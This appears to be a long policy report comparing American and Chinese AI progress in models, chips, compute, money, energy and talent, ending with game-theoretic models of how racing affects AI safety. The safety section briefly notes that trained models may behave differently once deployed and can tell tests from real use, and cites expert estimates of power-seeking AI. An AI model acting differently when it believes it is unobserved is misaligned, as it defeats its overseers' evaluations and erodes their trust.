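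Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and Alibaba sells access to some of its best models without publishing the weights, so comparisons of open-weight models leave these out. A much stronger secret Chinese model seems unlikely, because it would need a lot of scarce chips and companies like Moonshot attract customers and investors by showing what they have. If one exists, the published estimates exaggerate the American lead. The other errors in those estimates mostly make Chinese models look closer than they are.

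Tests made up of questions with right answers also cover only part of what people do at work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like data analysis but fell short at designing experiments and interpreting results. According to Mantell and Stewart, open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, but the result fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar work.

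### DeepSeek's R1

No Chinese model has alarmed Congress as much as R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was less than seven weeks old. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for output that cost $60 from OpenAI, and news reports said R1 had cost under $6 million to build. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Investors began to doubt that American companies needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and on January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

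The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it used as the base for R1. The company used 2,048 H800 chips for about eight weeks, or 2.788 million chip-hours. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total cost of $5.576 million.

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The sum also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 wasn't included either, but DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000.

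A sensible comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of one training run of a similar American model. That January, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous June, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper, but training costs were falling quickly for everyone. Amodei had a reason to play down a competitor, but he was right that many people were comparing the cost of one training run with the budget of a whole industry.

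Within days, Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wakeup call" for American industry. On January 29 Howard Lutnick told senators at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek had got around American export controls to use Nvidia's chips. The same day, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end nearly all AI trade and joint research with China. It never got a vote. In February, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices because its app sent users' data to China. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. The concern about user data is reasonable regardless of how good the models are.

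On April 8 a House Science subcommittee under Jay Obernolte held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Gregory Allen of CSIS wanted better enforcement of export controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to limit state AI laws. Each had favoured his policy before R1 existed. The hearing established that a Chinese company had built a very good model, but members couldn't tell from that alone which of the two men was right.

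R1 looks less like Sputnik now. The Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did, but R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's count, which starts from OpenAI's release of an early version of o1 in September 2024. Nvidia's share price recovered by the summer of 2025, since cheaper training didn't reduce the demand for chips.

The lasting change was the number of Chinese companies that could do similar work. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but it saw the release as a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI. By late 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai had both overtaken DeepSeek on some of the main indexes.

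### Whether the gap is closing

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the gap between open and closed models in two years of Artificial Analysis scores. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka published his estimate on that day, using a different index from the same company, and put the gap at 93 days.

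Dborin, whose company Doubleword publishes the blog, didn't trust the line either. He repeated the exercise with 18 separate tests and found that the average gap had stayed at just under five months. The gap on the main index had narrowed largely because of coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the gap had grown slightly.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports another trend that points to overtaking. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which put open models about 4.4 months behind. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch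 up in about 11 months. Mozilla makes open-source software and argues for open AI, so it has an interest in this result. The calculation also has the same weakness as Dborin's line, because it assumes that a follower will keep improving as fast when there is nobody left to follow.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cybersecurity in 2026 than in 2025. For AI in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) put it at four months in May 2026.

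| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI, general index | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) |
| Dborin, average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months (2024) | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
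| Stanford AI Index, Chatbot Arena | 1.7 percent (February 2025) | 2.7 percent (March 2026) |

The sharpest narrowing of the gap, the one on Chatbot Arena that Abiri describes, comes from the 2025 edition of the Stanford index and covers only the period to February 2025. Speakers still cite it as if it were continuing. The LessWrong post also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has widened since. The web page that tracks Artificial Analysis scores shows almost the opposite, with the gap at its widest, 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. R1 came out only a month later, so the two sources differ mainly on what has happened since.

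Since early 2025, a Chinese company has matched most new American models within a year, usually within about six months, so it is wrong to tell Congress that China is years behind in AI models. The gap has varied from about two months to ten, depending on the test and the week. These figures don't show China on course to overtake the United States by any particular date.

### Following and leading

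A company that is behind knows that what it is trying to build can work. It also learns from the leader's papers, staff and products, and avoids spending money on some of the ideas that failed for the leader. These advantages shrink as the company catches up, and a company in front has none of them. China could therefore stay three months behind for years without ever being able to take the lead.

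Amazon also trails the best closed models, even though it can buy all the advanced chips it can afford. Raschka found that its open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he says the idea that China will assuredly catch up spreads because it is a simple story. He thinks the long-run result depends more on who earns enough from AI to keep investing than on who has the ability.

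Still, followers sometimes take the lead. Chinese battery makers learned from Japanese and South Korean companies and then passed them. DeepSeek has published original training methods that researchers elsewhere have adopted, and Kimi K3 was briefly first on a coding leaderboard in July 2026. Overtaking is more likely when the gap is small, because one good idea or one American delay could be enough.

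This method counts the months a Chinese model takes to match a score that an American model has already reached. It can't show whether China can lead, because the best possible result for a Chinese model is a gap of zero. To measure a Chinese lead, researchers would have to find the first model to reach a new level on private tests in several fields and, if it was Chinese, count how long American companies took to match it.

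## Chips, money, energy and use: what could change the ranking by 2030

Whether a Chinese company could lead by 2030 depends more on the chips, money, electricity and researchers it will have by then than on how well Chinese models score on tests today. The United States is far ahead on chips and money, and China is far ahead on electricity and manufacturing. The two are closer on researchers, and nobody has a good measure of which country uses AI more.

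### Compute in operation

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that could do the same work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Customs records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

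Estimates of China's share run from 5 to 18 percent, depending on what researchers count. The lowest is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same data, but its figure is twice as high, probably because it counts the power that chips draw, and Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
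|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Just over 5 percent | Computing power of leading chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | About 10 percent | Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese chips |
| Europe 2031 | About 11 percent | Electricity the chips draw |
| 何 | About 18 percent | Number of chips |

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a total of about two million. If the legal part of that total is right, the total could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

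In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, enough power for about a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. China records a server's country of origin and Taiwan records its first destination, so the difference is equipment that travelled through other countries. Some of that equipment is ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

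Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody has a good count of those. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. But even 2.9 million would be only 17 percent of the world total.

A developer also needs many chips in one place to train a frontier model. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the capacity of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate that the site holds chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to be as large. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing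 power, which is over half of Epoch AI's estimate for all of China a year earlier.

China's computing power would have to grow very fast to catch up with America's, which is growing too. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the American stock of compute grew at that rate, China's would have to roughly quadruple every year from the end of 2026 to match it by the end of 2030.

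The one published forecast of China's share is much more modest. Europe 2031 assumes it will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, in line with forthcoming work from the AI Futures Project. That group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 that anticipated American chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. His record on AI is therefore good, but it is weak evidence of how well he can predict the output of Chinese chip factories.

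### Chips and memory made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through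 2028.

By then memory should be less scarce, and the weakness of the processors will matter more. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Chan says a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but he too thinks commercial use is probably years away.

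In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making this year. Chinese developers could therefore have enough Chinese chips in 2030 to train far better models than today's and still be far behind on compute.

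These estimates cover only Huawei. By Chan's figures, Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's market in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of those, so counting every Chinese company might roughly double the output. Including the other companies would add less in later years, because they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia still had 34 percent of China's market and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's claim in October 2025 that Nvidia's share was zero, unless IDC, the research firm behind the figures, was counting older or weaker chips.

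Chinese developers also find Huawei's chips harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that the leading Chinese AI companies still rely on Nvidia while they explore Chinese alternatives. This may be changing. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would be about as powerful as the Huawei site that Cottier and Bye studied. The cluster would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

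Some American accounts make the gap sound wider than it is. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei could increase its production a hundredfold by 2027 without reaching half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's production this year would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's current output.

CFR argues more convincingly that, through exports, Washington can change China's supply of compute faster than Huawei can. It calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also have more than doubled China's total compute, as estimated by Epoch AI. Actual sales were a small fraction of three million, but a future president could approve many more.

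A war or blockade around Taiwan would change the ranking most abruptly. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so the United States would keep the chips it has but lose most of its new supply, while China's SMIC could keep making weaker ones. China's overall economy would probably suffer more, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy. China can also apply pressure without a war. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips.

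### Money and electricity

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year before. These totals include warehouses and foreign data centres, but most of the growth is for AI.

Chinese companies spend roughly a tenth as much on data centres as American ones. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese internet firms to invest $70 billion in them in 2026, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data centre contractor Introl. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, less than Microsoft now spends in four months. The gap in private investment in AI companies is even wider, with $285.9 billion invested in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, according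 to Stanford figures cited by the website *US vs China*.

Beijing makes up some of the difference. Its new national venture capital fund aims to raise $138 billion for robotics and other technologies. But the fund is meant to last 20 years, and the four American companies spend about that much in two months.

Chinese developers also earn much less, which limits what they can reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones together have about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The American financial advantage could shrink quickly, however, if investors decided that AI companies would never earn enough to justify the spending. China would lose less if that happened because it has invested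 less.

China has the advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity the year before, compared with 51 gigawatts in the United States. That comparison overstates China's advantage, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. But China's actual output rose by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, equivalent to nearly 70 gigawatts running continuously.

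The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental research body, expected data centres in China to use about 175 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. China could meet that increase with less than four months of recent growth in its electricity supply. The agency expected an increase of about 240 terawatt-hours in the United States, roughly two years of growth in American supply. Its forecasts warrant caution because it underestimated the growth of solar power for most of two decades.

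Abundant power has helped China only a little so far. It lets Huawei make up for weaker, less efficient chips by connecting thousands of them, but the site in Inner Mongolia has room for just 286 megawatts of computing equipment. China doesn't have enough chips to use the electricity it could supply. America could develop the opposite problem. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. That is only 3 percent of its budget, but if such delays became common, American companies would own chips they couldn't switch on.

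### Researchers and use in industry

China trains more of the best AI researchers than the United States does, but more of them work in the United States. MacroPolo, a former think tank, tracked authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47 percent of the top fifth in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. In 2019, 59 percent had worked in the United States and 11 percent in China, so China was catching up fast.

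Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the country in 2025, according to Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The larger risk for the United States is that fewer young Chinese researchers will come, because they have good jobs at home or can't get visas. If that happens, China could have more of the world's best researchers by 2030, though they would still have much less compute for their experiments than researchers in the United States.

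Patents are a poor measure of either country's talent. China files many, but fewer than 10 percent of its applications are international, and American patents receive more citations worldwide, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

Estimates of AI use in China conflict. Microsoft put the share of working-age people using generative AI in late 2025 at about 16 percent in China and 28 percent in the United States. But China's official internet registry had counted 515 million users by June of that year, over a third of the population. Microsoft has few customers in China, so it may have missed users there, while the Chinese survey may have included anyone who had tried a chatbot once.

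China's advantage is clearer in factories. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Most of those robots repeat fixed movements without much AI, but the companies that make them have the parts, workers and customers to build smarter ones. Chan told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree had made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Unitree is profitable, unlike many of its competitors. American companies probably have better software for robots, and Chan says the industry widely regards Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology, but he doubts that American robot makers can match Chinese production.

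Jeffrey Ding thinks the country that spreads AI most widely will gain most from it. He has argued that China has been slow to spread earlier digital technologies beyond its biggest companies, and that measures of invention therefore overstate its power. AI could spread slowly there too, although the Chinese government is now trying to prevent this.

### What China is trying to do

In August 2025 the State Council published the AI Plus policy, which directs officials to promote AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and "new-generation" smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. Like the 2017 plan's target of a trillion-RMB industry, these targets depend on definitions.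 If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a smart device, China could reach 90 percent through ordinary phone replacement alone.

In March 2026, China's legislature approved a five-year plan covering the years to 2030. In it, the government made embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, one of its main priorities. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Chan compares the effort on chips to the Manhattan Project. On AGI, the government promised only to explore ways of developing general AI.

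Chan concludes that policymakers in Beijing want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, and that most of China's AI companies are running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Sheehan similarly thinks the leadership is mainly interested in what AI can do for economic growth. China's policies support both readings. Beijing has set targets for smart devices and left the frontier to companies that are short of chips, which would be strange if it thought that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others.

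The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. Alibaba is the most important of the three because it has a profitable business to pay for the attempt. The US government has no AGI programme either. In both countries companies are the ones trying to build AGI, so a Chinese company could build it first even if Chan is completely right about the Chinese government.

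Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to the government's priorities and partly to the shortage of chips and capital. To the extent that the shortage is the reason, Chinese companies would put more into frontier models as soon as they had the chips.

Governments can also change their view of AI within months. In 2026 the Trump administration went from postponing a voluntary testing order to something close to licensing. If Chinese leaders saw a Chinese model hack as well as the best American ones, they could decide just as fast that frontier models mattered more than smart devices. One sign would be the government reserving most of Huawei's chips for one or two developers. DeepSeek's cluster in Inner Mongolia would take a large enough share of those chips to raise the question of whether this is already happening, but no public evidence shows that Beijing arranged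 it.

For now, Chan and Sheehan have the stronger argument about what the Chinese government is doing. Their argument helps a member of Congress decide whether to fund a crash programme today, but it is much less useful for predicting policy in 2029.

### Four ways to lead in 2030

If leading means having **the best model**, a Chinese company would have to reach a new level of ability before any American one, probably with a fraction of the compute. It could do this by finding a much more efficient method and keeping it secret for a while, which would be a change for companies that publish their weights and technical reports. It could also benefit if a financial crash, a power shortage or a loss of chips from Taiwan delayed American companies.

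Lin Junyang's estimate for this outcome, at most 20 percent within five years, is an insider's guess, and he has no public record as a forecaster. Eric Schmidt has one, and he has been wrong in both directions despite having better access to both countries' AI companies than almost anyone in Congress. In 2017 he thought China might catch up within about five years, which was too soon. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two to three years, but DeepSeek released R1 eight months later.

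China is least likely to lead in **total compute**. Huawei would have to produce about six to eight times its output in the optimistic case to make as much computing power in 2030 as Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Even then, the United States would still have the chips it bought in the meantime. Nothing in China's published plans would put it ahead. That would take both a long interruption of American chip supply and a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking.

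**Use in the economy** is China's best chance to lead, and it may already be ahead in manufacturing. To lead overall, it would need ordinary hospitals, farms and small companies to use AI as readily as its big technology companies do, which Ding doubts. It would also need more chips, because using a model takes computing power, as training one does. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the Taiwanese-born investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that within five years China would be well ahead in face and speech recognition and level with America in autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, but still behind in AI for business. He was roughly right about recognition and business, and too optimistic about cars. He didn't foresee the large language models that now dominate the argument in Congress, and a forecast for 2030 could also miss new technologies.

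The ranking by **world market share** already depends on what is counted. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to Chan. But the companies that publish them earn little from it, and to lead in revenue they would have to persuade foreign users to pay. Gaining share in hardware is harder. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips around the world in September 2026 because it couldn't make enough for customers at home. Huawei would need chips to export before it could reach the 80 percent of the world market that David Sacks warned about.

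## What racing does to AI safety

The race to lead in AI by 2030 may affect how carefully companies build it, whichever country wins. If racing makes a disaster more likely, a policy that speeds up American AI development could do more harm than the Chinese lead it would prevent.

AI safety here means keeping powerful AI under human control and preventing its misuse. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour they like. Rendall and colleagues point out that this can teach a model to do what its trainers want, but leaves them largely ignorant of why the model behaves that way. It may then act very differently once customers are using it. Tests don't fully solve the problem, because frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use. In the 2023 survey of AI experts that their paper cites, 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Careful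 testing and better training methods take time that a company in a race is reluctant to spend.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known mathematical treatment of the subject. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

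The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins, however careful it is. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, so the most reckless one wins.

The last quantity is enmity, *e*, which measures how bad each team thinks a rival's success would be. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

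Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because either AI would work with probability *s* and the team prefers its own by *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

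s = μ / (n × e)

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 percent risk of disaster. Three teams face a 67 percent risk. The extra team raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from carelessness but gains as much as before by cutting corners. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

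The zero is not a realistic estimate, because the model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting enough delay, and no AI company knows how to do that yet. The model is still useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

### How race framing acts on enmity

Race framing mostly affects enmity (*e*). A member of Congress who calls China the "supervillain" of the contest, or says that whoever wins will set the rules for generations, is claiming that a Chinese success would be terrible. An American developer who believes this will accept a higher risk of disaster to avoid losing. If Chinese developers hear the same speeches and conclude that America wants to dominate them, their enmity rises too.

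The speeches may still be right. If a Chinese victory really would bring a permanent dictatorship, an *e* close to 1 is accurate, and the danger comes more from the situation than from how politicians describe it. Enmity is an input to the model, so the model can't show how high it should be. But it shows that exaggerating the stakes is dangerous, even when the speaker only wants a larger research budget.

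Race framing may also change how much risk officials will tolerate. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI than engineers apply to other critical systems. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr thought society should decide how much risk to accept, and suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.

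Starr's example of power stations is good evidence that a country can set safety limits during an arms race, but the weapons programme was much less careful. In the 1940s, the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, released radioactive iodine over nearby farms, and the government kept the releases secret for decades. This suggests that the pressure to neglect safety is worst in whatever part of a technology officials think will decide the race.

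### When teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how strong it or its rivals are has to plan for an average race. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

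In the version of the model where every team's skill is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up could overtake by being more reckless, but if the gap is wide enough, it would rather lose than take the risk required. Telling American developers that China is "nanoseconds behind", as Jensen Huang did, could therefore make them less careful, whether or not it is true.

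The finding about information is probably the least reliable part of the model, because each team makes only one decision and never gets to react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and speed up or slow down at any moment. Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. Their model seems more realistic for two companies that might agree to slow down, since neither would keep the agreement if it couldn't check on the other.

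### What later models change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing AI firms, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of safety research. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can occur, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

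*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that two selfish competitors may slow down once both can see that the danger is serious. In its model the winner takes everything, so a country that expects its rival to keep going gains little by waiting. It would suffer as much from the rival's disaster as from its own, and if there was no disaster it would have lost the race. President Trump has expressed the same winner-takes-all assumption, saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who thinks AI will be more like an ordinary industry, with profits for second place, has less reason to expect a reckless race.

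Armstrong and colleagues also assume that making AI safer always slows its development, but sometimes it doesn't. Training models on human ratings of their answers, which safety researchers at OpenAI helped to develop, also made chatbots much more useful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses, which bear some of the losses when it goes wrong. More competition among those businesses generally leads the AI company to invest more in safety. But this result covers harms that customers notice and bear themselves. They have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would hit everyone.

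Safety work can even increase the danger. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner, much as better brakes can lead drivers to go faster. In the model, closely matched rivals are also particularly dangerous, which is consistent with the findings of Armstrong and colleagues.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that only the winner's safety matters. If an American company builds a powerful AI carefully, and a less careful Chinese company builds an equally powerful one four months later, the second AI could still cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes a related simplification, that a disaster affects every firm equally. Some disasters might mostly hurt the country where they began, which would give its government a stronger reason to be careful.

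A little evidence also comes from an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The result may not carry over to companies, because the players did not risk a real catastrophe or answer to boards, lawyers and customers. If it does carry over, keeping Chinese developers behind might make them less careful, a risk that supporters of chip controls seldom consider.

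### Whether a lead buys safety

Defenders of the race framing can use the same model. If the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, America should get further ahead, because a company with no close rival has room to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to get safety right. Dario Amodei made a similar case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. In his plan, a common legal framework would address the race among companies within the democracies.

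The best safety argument for export controls is that a lead over China would give the US time to be careful. It is a poor argument for removing safety rules at home, because that would defeat the purpose of the lead. Abiri argues against deregulation partly on the grounds that leads in AI don't last.

A lead of a few months improves safety, but less than people might hope. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by a year. In the public version of Armstrong's model, with enmity at 1, a developer with a three-month lead takes a quarter of the necessary precautions, which leaves a 75 percent risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the developer takes half of them. Chip controls lengthen the lead, but frightening accounts of what China would do with AI raise enmity, so a politician who promotes both could cancel out some of the benefit of a longer lead.

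*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives another way to estimate the value of an extra month. It models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk figure comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. In the model, each additional month of safety research cuts the remaining risk by about 8 percent.

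At that rate, the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed an American model in November 2026 would reduce a 75 percent risk to about 69 percent. A gap of seven months, which is Yusuf Mahmood's estimate, would reduce it to about 53 percent. Both figures leave out the small extra danger during the wait itself. These reductions would be very worthwhile but would leave the risk far too high. Gan chose the 8 percent to fit the AI Futures Project's guess about how much government safety reviews would help, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

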